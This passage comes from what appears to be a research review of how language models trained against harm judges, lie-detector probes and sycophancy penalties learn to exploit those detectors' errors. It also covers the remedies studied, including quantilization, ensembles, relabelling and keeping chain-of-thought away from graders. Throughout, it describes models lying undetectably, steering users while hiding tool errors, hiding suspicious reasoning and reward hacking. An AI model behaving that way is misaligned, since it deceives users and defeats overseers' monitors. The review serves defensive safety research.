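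The model could learn which users to exploit even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When favourite colour was the only difference between two equally common kinds of user, it learned to exploit those who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

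This targeting makes the behaviour hard to find, because random checks would rarely include an exploitable user. The model trained on that population scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Four ways to veto a conversation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the problem.

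They then added an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations before each update and vetoed the ones it considered harmful. They compared four designs:

1. A general prompt asks whether the chatbot's behaviour is harmful, and the researchers discard the conversation if the judge says yes.
2. A longer prompt gives the judge a set of principles, like a constitution, to apply.
3. The judge rates the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discard anything above 2. They average over the probabilities the judge gives to each rating, so the scores can fall between whole numbers.
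4. The judge uses the first prompt, but the researchers keep the vetoed conversations as bad examples, so that training pushes the model away from them.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design was clearly the best, and combining the advantages of the third and fourth did not seem to help. In the booking environment, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking. This is harder to catch, because a user who was talked out of a trip won't arrive at the airport and find that the booking doesn't exist.

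The judge had the information it needed to detect this. Its input included the tool's error, and its instructions stated that users couldn't see the error and gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected the veto to work under these conditions.

The researchers also looked at the conversations the judge approved and found both of the failures described in the previous section. In the booking and advice environments, many of the approved conversations were still harmful, so the judge was making errors and the policy was learning from them. In therapy talk and political questions, the approved conversations were much less harmful than the model's average output, and the researchers describe them as borderline, but the model still learned to behave harmfully most of the time.

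The second result likely occurred because a veto removes conversations without changing how the remaining ones rank. If users reward encouragement, the top-rated conversations left after filtering are those that encourage the user as much as the judge allows. Training on these makes the model more encouraging, and the discarded conversations don't counteract this, so the model can go past the judge's boundary. Edge-gaming against a penalty would instead leave it near the boundary. Using vetoed conversations as bad examples should correct this, but it didn't clearly outperform the other designs.

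GPT-4o-mini also did most of the measuring of harm after training, so the results may understate manipulation that it can't detect. But the measurements used more specific questions than the veto did, such as whether the chatbot had nudged the user not to book. The study of sales chats suggested that judges tend to do better with narrow questions.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

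In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a trained detector instead of a prompted judge. They imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone tells them it is a lie, while expensive labellers can recognise lies. The developer pays the expensive labellers to check 5% of the data and trains a probe on their answers. The probe then flags suspected lies in the rest of the data, and the expensive labellers review only the flagged examples.

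Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie. No people labelled the answers. An answer counted as a lie only if it directly contradicted the background. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The background includes a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to children, and the lie is that nothing has happened.

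A formula, rather than labellers, chose between the two answers to each question. It assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, then converted these rewards into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time. The paper reports that a detected lie won 5% of the time, but its formula gives about 12%.

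If the probe detects a share *t* of all lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying at random earns more only if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. With a better probe, a policy can gain from lying only if it finds the kinds of lie that the probe misses.

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels with two methods. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model generates eight answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is *on-policy* training because the model learns from its own answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is *off-policy*, trains the model to prefer the chosen answer in each existing pair, and the model generates no answers of its own during training.

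The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The third column is calculated from the formula above.

| Method | Share of lies the probe detects | Average reward of a random lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the second case, a random lie earned much less reward than the truth, yet the model lied almost always. Nearly all its answers scored below the probe's threshold, so it had evidently learned which lies the probe would miss. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more honest answers.

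As the detection rate fell, models trained with GRPO switched abruptly from mostly honest to lying more than 85% of the time. Different passages of the paper put the switch at about 60%, 70% or 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, so DPO may have avoided making the model much worse without making it very honest.

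The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, had a strong effect on GRPO when the probe detected about 70% of lies. With the penalty's weight β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, the model gave every answer in the same stock form. As β increased, the rate of lying fell towards zero. β mattered much less when the probe detected about 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

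Even with a 95% detection rate, an undetected lie earns more than the truth, so honesty is not the best strategy. Suppose the reward model had learned the assumed rewards perfectly. The KL penalty formula given earlier implies that the best policy at the standard β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an undetected lie against the truth by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. The policy would remain mostly honest only if undetected lies were extremely rare at the start.

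So the honest models were probably honest because their reward model couldn't predict which lies would go undetected. Cundy and Gleave similarly suggest that a more sensitive probe leaves too few undetected lies in the training data for the reward model to learn from. When they gave a second reward model the true reward for every answer, GRPO produced deceptive policies at higher detection rates than before. More data and better reward models could both make the detector's gaps easier to find, which is worrying for developers who have them. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear effect of size.

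In a cheaper variant, the developer skips the review and penalises every answer the probe flags. Preliminary results were similar at detection rates between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms become more common, lying increased again, perhaps because the false alarms revealed what the probe was reacting to. This variant may be more relevant to manipulation detectors, which would usually work without a reviewer.

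### A sycophancy penalty under light pressure

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, report a clear success. They trained a probe on just under 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations as it scored them. They used the probe's score as a penalty, weighted to vary about three quarters as much as the ordinary reward, so the reward still had more influence.

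To test the penalty, they asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems, after telling it that the user liked the poem, disliked it, or had no stated opinion. They calculated how often the comment was more positive than the one written for a user with no stated opinion, and measured sycophancy as the gap between that percentage when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. GPT-4 compared the comments, so the measure didn't rely on the probe. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments for each prompt, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the gap larger with the ordinary reward and smaller with the penalty.

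Papadatos and Freedman also tried a second reward model, which reduced sycophancy even without the penalty and reduced it further with the penalty. In both cases, though, some of the probe's training examples were comments on other poems that users had liked or disliked, so the test was close to the training data.

They also applied little optimization pressure, because they selected from finished drafts instead of training the chatbot. By the formula for best-of-*n* sampling, choosing the best of 32 drafts shifts a system's output distribution by about 2.5 nats. If one draft in a thousand is a high-scoring error, a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of containing one. The experiment shows that a learned penalty can remove a good deal of sycophancy at this level of pressure. GRPO applies far more pressure and can find such errors, as Cundy and Gleave's results show.

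### Random errors do less damage

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real detectors with artificial ones whose mistakes were random. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO and repeated each experiment ten times. In the first task, the model had to write programs that passed tests, but it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The researchers penalised it whenever a probe or an LLM judge flagged cheating, but it still learned to cheat in most runs.

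For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by reversing some of the correct labels at random. The 90% and 70% versions did as well as the real detectors or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors don't follow a pattern, so the policy can't learn to produce outputs that trigger them. With the simulated 90% detector, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for an honest attempt. This supports the earlier argument that a detector's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it will keep working during training.

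A second detector may not reveal the problem either. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same outputs. A developer using one of them as an independent check would have missed some of the same problems.

Changing the penalty's weight had the effects one would expect from the example of the four messages. When the penalty was light, the model cheated despite it. Heavier penalties suppressed more of the cheating but also made the model more likely to evade the detector. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty had double weight and rose in proportion to the score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

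The second task is closer to manipulation. Patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It became more sycophantic despite the higher reward for correct answers. A simple probe penalty did not reduce the sycophancy, and a simple judge penalty reduced it slightly.

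Wong and colleagues then redesigned both interventions. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, added easier questions and used a stronger judge. With the probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Compared with training without a detector, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without a reward for agreeing with mistaken patients. Medical accuracy dropped only slightly with the probe and not at all with the judge.

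In the third task, the model wrote short biographies and earned more reward for including more facts, which led it to invent them. The redesigned judge stopped this completely, but the redesigned probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data, but only about 30% of those the model produced as it learned to invent facts. Wong and colleagues also cite studies in which penalising a model for suspicious reasoning sometimes taught it to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving.

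### Knowing the errors in advance

The policies described so far had to discover a detector's mistakes through training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had been given descriptions of such mistakes beforehand. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, wanted a model with a hidden goal so that other teams could practise uncovering it. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained the model on artificial articles and reports that described these errors as real.

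Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, partly through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had those errors. The model also began to exploit the other five more often, although the training hadn't rewarded this. It also exploited new errors described only in a news article in the prompt. The model had exploited the errors no more than usual until this later training, so reading about them wasn't enough to cause the change.

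Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. After DPO training, the model also exploited errors that had been held out of training. Training it only to imitate high-reward answers generalised less well. DPO had been the safer method in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, possibly because the model couldn't tell from the preference pairs alone which lies the probe would miss. The Llama model had read a description of every error, and off-policy training was enough to make it exploit errors beyond those in the pairs.

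Real models may also learn the weaknesses of real detectors, since papers on manipulation detection report which tactics their systems miss and can end up in later models' training data. An assistant rewarded for getting past a detector with a few of these tactics might then try others described in the papers. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how likely it is, because the researchers wrote the documents to teach the model the errors and rewarded it heavily for using them.

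### How much of this applies to manipulation?

A short literature search found no experiment that trained a model against a detector fitted to human labels of manipulation, though one may exist. Gao and colleagues, who built the ReaMent dataset, trained detectors on human labels but didn't train another model against them. *CogManip* (2026) tests how language models manipulate a simulated user over several turns, but doesn't train them to stop.

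Cundy and Gleave's probe is the closest substitute, but its task was easier. A lie had to contradict the background facts, so every example had a definite answer, and the expensive labellers never made mistakes. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can find a detector's errors, but not what happens when people disagree or when manipulation fools the labellers. Even a detector that had perfectly learned their definition of lying would miss the assistant's omission of the lost weekend, unless the overseer asked about downtime and the assistant denied it.

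Cundy and Gleave's detection rates may also be higher than detectors can achieve for manipulation. The sales-chat detector described earlier caught only about two thirds of exploitative replies in a realistic mixture. At around that rate, the GRPO models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments were mostly deceptive. The detection rate needed to avoid this depends on the rewards and the dataset, so it won't be the same for manipulation, but a developer can't assume that current detectors reach it.

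Williams and colleagues studied behaviour that most people would call manipulation, but their detector was a model prompted to judge harm. It might have approved the steering in the booking environment because it rated a cancelled trip as harmless, even if it would have classified the chatbot's behaviour as manipulative when prompted to. A detector trained on people's judgments of manipulation might have caught it. But a question about whether someone should travel in bad weather is usually innocent, and an annotator reading a short transcript might not realise that the chatbot was covering up an error.

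The users were also simulated. Real users get bored, change their minds and sometimes learn the truth weeks later, which would make their ratings noisier and could slow the learning of manipulative tactics. But real people probably also have weaknesses that a small language model playing a user doesn't have. The policies trained with reinforcement learning against a detector, or with filtered feedback, were small by 2026 standards. A larger policy may find gaps in the detector more quickly, while a larger detector may have fewer of them, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

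A more direct test could use the booking environment but replace the harm judge with a detector trained on human manipulation labels, using its score as a penalty. People who could see the tool's error would then judge conversations from before and after training. As in the example of the four messages, comparing their judgments with the detector's scores would show whether the policy had exploited the detector's errors or settled on borderline cases.

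The comparison with random errors would be harder to repeat for manipulation. Wong and colleagues could check automatically whether a program had cheated, so they had a correct label for every new output and could reverse some of those labels. For manipulation, people would have to judge each new message during training. Selecting the best of a few dozen drafts for several hundred prompts would require thousands of judgments, and reinforcement learning would need far more.

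## What makes a learned detector harder to game?

A detector's rare errors do the most harm under heavy optimization, so developers can protect a detector by optimizing against it less. They can also make it stricter, retrain it on what the policy has learned to write, or keep its score out of training. Most of these remedies help with detector errors, but only a few help with borderline cases.

### Limiting the optimization

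The usual limit on optimization is a KL penalty, and a strong one kept a model mostly honest in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a lie detector. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast this protection weakens as the penalty is reduced. In their test, a language model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. An LLM judge, prompted to reward agreement with the user, scored the right answer and the user's. On its own, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimizing for the judge's score would raise this to 6% with a penalty weight of 1, 13% with a weight of 0.5, 38% with 0.25, and 90% with 0.125. The researchers calculated these figures from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, without training a model.

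The penalty doesn't correct the detector. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since the policy still maximizes the same faulty score, only over a smaller range of behaviour. It also notes that some recent large-scale training methods for reasoning omit the penalty, including one that uses rule-based rewards. But a rule that checks the answer to a sum is much harder to exploit than a manipulation detector, so the success of these methods is a poor reason to drop the penalty here.

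Other restraints may work better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that penalises steep gradients, which favours models whose score changes little when their parameters change slightly. With each method at its best strength, gradient regularisation usually beat the KL penalty. When the reward model was strong and the policy exploited it less, gradient regularisation did slightly worse than periodically updating the penalty's reference model.

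Early stopping ends training before the policy has found the detector's worst errors. It is hard to know when to stop, because the detector's score keeps improving. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that an LLM judge would score highly, and collected human judgments at ten checkpoints. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and the human judgments fell from 0.84 to 0.61. An automatic alarm based on this correlation went off at the fourth checkpoint. Across their experiments, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people noticed that quality had dropped.

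Akter and colleagues also checked whether a high score depended on presentation. They changed the formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and separately paraphrased the content. If reformatting affected the score much more than paraphrasing, the model was probably exploiting the judge. A similar test might catch an assistant that had learned to lower its manipulation score with a polite phrase. It wouldn't catch the omission of the weekend offline, because every rewording would omit it too. Early stopping does little about borderline messages, because a policy can reach them without finding a rare mistake.

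Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016, called quantilization. A quantilizer takes the outputs a trusted system would normally produce, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of them, and picks one at random. Suppose 94.9% of the assistant's ordinary drafts are plain advice, 3% use false urgency, 2% leave out the weekend and 0.1% are subtle steering. In the earlier example, using the flawed detector with a penalty weight of 1 gave these messages final scores of 0.95, 0.70, 1.05 and 1.30 respectively.

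With *q* at 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring tenth of the drafts. Steering and omission score highest and make up only 2.1% of all drafts, so they all fall in that tenth and each becomes ten times as likely to be chosen. Plain advice makes up the other 79% of the tenth. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), outputs that tie at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to how common they were. The last row of the table uses invented figures for the share of people who would call each message manipulative.

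| Message | Ordinary drafts | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.02 | Always the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 94.9% | 95.8% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| False urgency | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective omission | 2% | 4% | 20% | 95% | 0% |
| Subtle steering | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Average share of people who object | 9% | 7% | 15% | 52% | 80% |

A quantilizer can't make any message more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If the average harm from ordinary drafts is *c*, the quantilizer's average harm is at most *c*/*q*, even if the developers don't know which drafts the detector misjudges. Best-of-*n* sampling is riskier for the same amount of optimization. Choosing the best of 26 drafts and quantilizing at 0.1 both shift the system by about 2.3 nats if no scores tie, but the best of 26 is a steering message 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% for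 the quantilizer.

Quantilization gives less protection against borderline messages, because it only keeps rare errors fairly rare. At *q* = 0.1, the assistant leaves out the weekend ten times as often as in its ordinary drafts, and people object to more of its messages. At *q* = 0.5, the main change is that false urgency disappears, which may be all that developers should expect from a detector this unreliable.

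Quantilization's guarantee depends on the quality of the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the distribution comes from an assistant already trained on approval, many of the outputs in it may be manipulative.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of messages. If the assistant quantilizes each message separately at 0.1, a particular series of seven can become up to ten million times as likely as before. The week of small questions about costs is such a series, so developers would have to quantilize whole conversations. They would also have to choose *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an early analysis of quantilizing agents with a faulty reward signal, did not settle how an agent could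 adjust its own threshold as it learns.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says weaker optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts everything the system does, including useful work. The paper also describes a narrower restriction, training the system only on short-term outcomes. If training rewarded each message only for its immediate effect, the assistant would have no reason to ask leading questions on Monday to get an approval on Friday. It could still gain from a single message that left out the weekend.

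### Making the detector cautious

Several detectors trained on the same task will make somewhat different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine reward models: average their scores, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract an amount that grows with the disagreement between models. For manipulation detectors, the equivalent of taking the lowest reward is taking the highest probability of manipulation.

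Suppose five detectors score the subtle steering at 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.70, for an average of 0.23. With a penalty weight of 1, steering then earns 1.40 − 0.23 = 1.17 and still beats plain advice at 0.95. The 2023 paper also warns against relying on the average, because the policy can exploit a single badly mistaken model. If developers use the highest score instead, steering earns only 0.70. They can also add five times the variance to the average. The variance here is about 0.056, so steering earns about 0.89, and plain advice wins if the detectors agree on its score.

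Training and running five large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared model with several small scoring layers on top, and reports that this worked as well as a full ensemble. This design may be worse at catching manipulation, though, because the scoring layers can't detect anything the shared model fails to represent.

Taking the highest score only helps if at least one detector gets the message right. If five detectors each missed 20% of manipulative messages independently, all five would miss only about 0.03% of them. But detectors usually learn from the same labels. If annotators were fooled by a tenth of the manipulative messages and labelled them harmless, the detectors could all learn to do the same, and the ensemble would then miss at least 10%. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite a 2024 paper whose title states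 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Disagreement between reward models is also a mediocre warning sign. In tests by Akter and colleagues, it detected exploitation of the judge with an F1 of 0.687, compared with 0.734 for their own method.

A cautious rule that flags a message whenever any detector flags it also refuses more legitimate persuasion. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are manipulative. A single detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the honest messages, which is 297. Suppose five such detectors make independent false alarms, and half of each one's misses come from labels they all share. Together they catch about 90 of the manipulative messages, but they also flag 14% of the honest ones, or about 1,400. That is about 110 more honest messages flagged for each additional manipulative one caught, and only 6% of the flagged messages are manipulative.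 The assumed 3% isn't pessimistic, since Akter and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate cases, or 3.1% when it used only the most trustworthy comparisons, and it then missed more of the real ones.

The honest messages that a cautious detector refuses are the ones most like manipulation, such as a warning about a real danger, a reminder of a real deadline or a sincere compliment. If the supplier's offer does expire tonight, the overseer needs to know. An assistant that can rewrite a refused message may still get the fact across in a drier form, so a veto does less harm when the assistant has several attempts than when it has only one. During training, however, the assistant may learn to avoid mentioning deadlines or giving warnings at all.

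Developers can partly avoid this drawback by letting the detector abstain. It might accept messages that score below 0.2, reject those above 0.8 and send the rest to a person. Akter and colleagues did something similar when rewordings of a text failed automatic checks for preserved meaning. In those cases their false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%, and a procedure that included human checks brought it down to 4.2%. People reviewed only 4.2% of the checkpoints, which took about 25 minutes per training run. Human review would take far more time for a manipulation detector that checked every message, if many were borderline.

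Abstention, in which the detector refers uncertain messages to human reviewers, is one of the few remedies aimed at borderline cases. A detector trained on soft labels should give these cases middling scores, which would trigger a review. The developers still have to decide what happens to messages nobody has time to review. If those messages go unpenalised, the policy will learn to write messages that score 0.5. Abstention also doesn't catch subtle steering that scores 0.10, because that score is wrong but too low to trigger a review.

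A conservative concept is meant to deal with confident errors of this sort. Alignment researchers, including Yudkowsky, discussed the idea around 2016. An ordinary classifier draws a boundary between its harmless and manipulative examples and accepts everything on the harmless side, including messages very different from its training examples. A conservative detector accepts a message only if it closely resembles known harmless ones. For instance, it could measure the distance between the message's activations and those of the nearest verified harmless example, and reject the message if that distance exceeds a set limit. If the developers verify only examples that nearly everyone considers harmless, the detector will also reject most borderline messages.

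This protects against new tactics as long as they look new. A week of questions about costs might look unlike any known harmless conversation, even if each question is ordinary. The message that omits the weekend is even harder to detect, because an honest supplier with no downtime could send exactly the same words. Developers would have to give the detector the facts about the weekend to compare along with the message. There seems to be little evidence on how well conservative concepts detect manipulation. A detector built on them would probably also reject many harmless messages, since people keep finding new ways to be honest, such as an unusual analogy or a frank admission that the plan might fail.

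### Keeping the labels current

Developers can use the policy to expose the detector's errors, have people judge the resulting messages, and retrain the detector on those judgments. Researchers at Anthropic repeated this process with a reward model in 2022, partly because reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in their training data.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show why the source of the new examples matters so much. Suppose developers label a sample of messages, use the labels to correct the detector, and then train the policy with a KL penalty of weight β. The policy's shortfall compared with one trained on the true reward is at most

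*C* × *V* / (2β).

*V* is the variance of the corrected detector's remaining error over the kind of messages that people labelled. *C* measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the policy trained on the corrected detector, the ideal policy, or any policy between them could make a message more common than it was in the labelled sample.

In an earlier example, a KL penalty of weight 0.05 let subtle steering grow from 0.1% of the assistant's messages to 52%. If the developers label 256 of the assistant's original messages, they can expect only about 0.26 examples of steering, so the detector will probably stay wrong about it. In this case, *C* is at least 520. If they instead label 256 messages from the trained assistant, they can expect about 133 examples.

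The trivia test gave a similar result. With a penalty weight of 0.25, a model optimized against the uncorrected judge answered wrongly 37.7% of the time. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers only reduced this to 33%, while the same number of labels on the optimized model's own answers reduced it to 4.8%. The paper's preferred method, envelope sampling, reduced it to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%. This method starts from the optimized model's outputs but gives extra weight to the ones it rarely produces, in case a slightly different reward would make them common. Collecting a label for every right and wrong answer took more than 14,000 draws from the original model, about 1,055 from the optimized one and 450 with envelope sampling.

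In another experiment, a small model was trained to write medical notes from transcripts of consultations. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing a pulse or blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. After training, 19.8% of notes had three or more invented vital signs when the eight came from the original model, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The rate before training was 1.6%. In a shorter comparison, labelled notes from the optimized model worked at least as well as those from envelope sampling. The experiment suggests that a few labels can be enough if they show the mistake that training encourages. But a stronger language model stood in for physicians, so it doesn't show how well human labels would work.

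Developers can end up relabelling repeatedly because manipulation takes many forms, whereas inventing a blood pressure is a single, recognisable trick. Once the detector has learned to recognise leading questions, the policy moves to whatever now earns the most reward, and the developers need labels for that. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that overrated four bad outputs by 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 points. With a KL weight of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would produce the first about 20 times as often as the second and 665 times as often as the fourth. Nearly all the labels from that policy would concern the first output, so the policy could still exploit the second in the next round. Envelope sampling is meant to label several such errors at once.

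In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between training a policy and a reward model for four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model judged which answers were better in place of people, and the researchers trained a new, smaller reward model on these comparisons. Exploitation of the reward model decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. This makes sense for manipulation too, since a detector retrained only on the latest messages could stop recognising earlier tactics.

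Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from the original model in each round was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. An assistant that learned to steer its overseer in one round may therefore keep doing so after the detector improves.

The race converges only if each correction carries over to related tactics. If labelling leading questions about costs also helps the detector recognise leading questions about security, the number of unknown tactics can shrink quickly. If it doesn't, the developers are patching one behaviour at a time, and Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy applies to the learned detector too. The amount of optimization also can't grow faster than the detector improves. Rarer errors take only slightly more optimization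 to find, so a developer who trains each new policy much harder can lose ground in every round.

Above all, people have to label the new messages correctly. In these experiments, the reference labels were either correct by definition or came from a stronger model that the researchers treated as correct. Human labellers may miss a well-hidden omission in every round, and retraining won't correct that unless the labellers get better information, such as access to company records. For borderline messages, new labels show that people disagree, but the developers still have to decide how strict the penalty should be.

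### Keeping a detector out of training

If a detector plays no part in training, then training doesn't push the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical example. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model (here, one that doesn't manipulate people), and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. Of the models trained without the test, 9% would be aligned and pass, and another 9% would be misaligned and pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

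Now suppose the developer penalises models for failing the test, and a small change in the parameters is enough to turn any model that visibly manipulates people into one that does so undetected. All the trained models then pass, but each still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. In the post's comparison, Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French and gives a million pounds to the first who can. Bob offers the same prize for the same test but announces both on a poster one street away, so anyone with a phone can look up the answer before reaching him.

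The second calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that training against the test never improves a model. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a learned penalty, and so did Wong and colleagues. Using a detector only for checking also requires a lot of training. In the example, 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does, and half of the models that pass would still be manipulative. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are worth training on and others are better kept for checking. For manipulation, a developer could train against one detector and check the result with another.

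The two detectors then have to make different mistakes. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, judges not used in training also became much less accurate on the trained model's outputs, so a second language model with a similar prompt is a poor choice. A detector that uses different evidence or learned from different people's labels should be better. To test this, developers could train a disposable model against one detector and measure how much worse the other becomes at recognising the manipulation that remains.

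OpenAI is trying to protect a source of evidence in much the same way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning of its most capable models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Penalties for suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it, and monitors that read the reasoning could then lose their value. Such monitors could also help detect manipulation, because a message that omits the weekend looks innocent, but the reasoning behind it might include a decision not to mention the downtime.

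The separation is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI accidentally let graders read the reasoning during some training of earlier models. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

A detector that is never used in a reward can still lose its value if developers keep using its verdicts to choose between models. The loss is slow because a verdict on a whole model carries much less information than a score on every message. Choosing the best of 20 finished models shifts the choice by only about 2 nats. If the developers discarded each failed model and drew a new training method at random, the even odds in the example would hold however many times they repeated the check.

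In practice, developers look at what the detector flagged, change the training and try again, and some of their changes hide the manipulation instead of removing it. Suppose 10% of the candidates are still aligned, but each round of changes doubles the share of manipulative models that pass, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. The chance that a model which passes is aligned then falls from 50% to 33%, 20% and 11%, close to the 10% it would be without the detector. The post's author concedes that developers can overfit to a check in this way, but considers this much less of a problem than training against one.

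Developers can slow a detector's decline by counting how often they use it to make decisions, and by telling the team that trains the model only whether the model passed or failed. They can also hold several detectors in reserve and use the last one only before release. These precautions don't settle borderline cases, because the reserve detectors also have to classify disputed messages. If a company has revised its assistant twenty times in response to the same detector, people with access to the facts should judge a fresh sample of the assistant's messages before the company trusts another pass.
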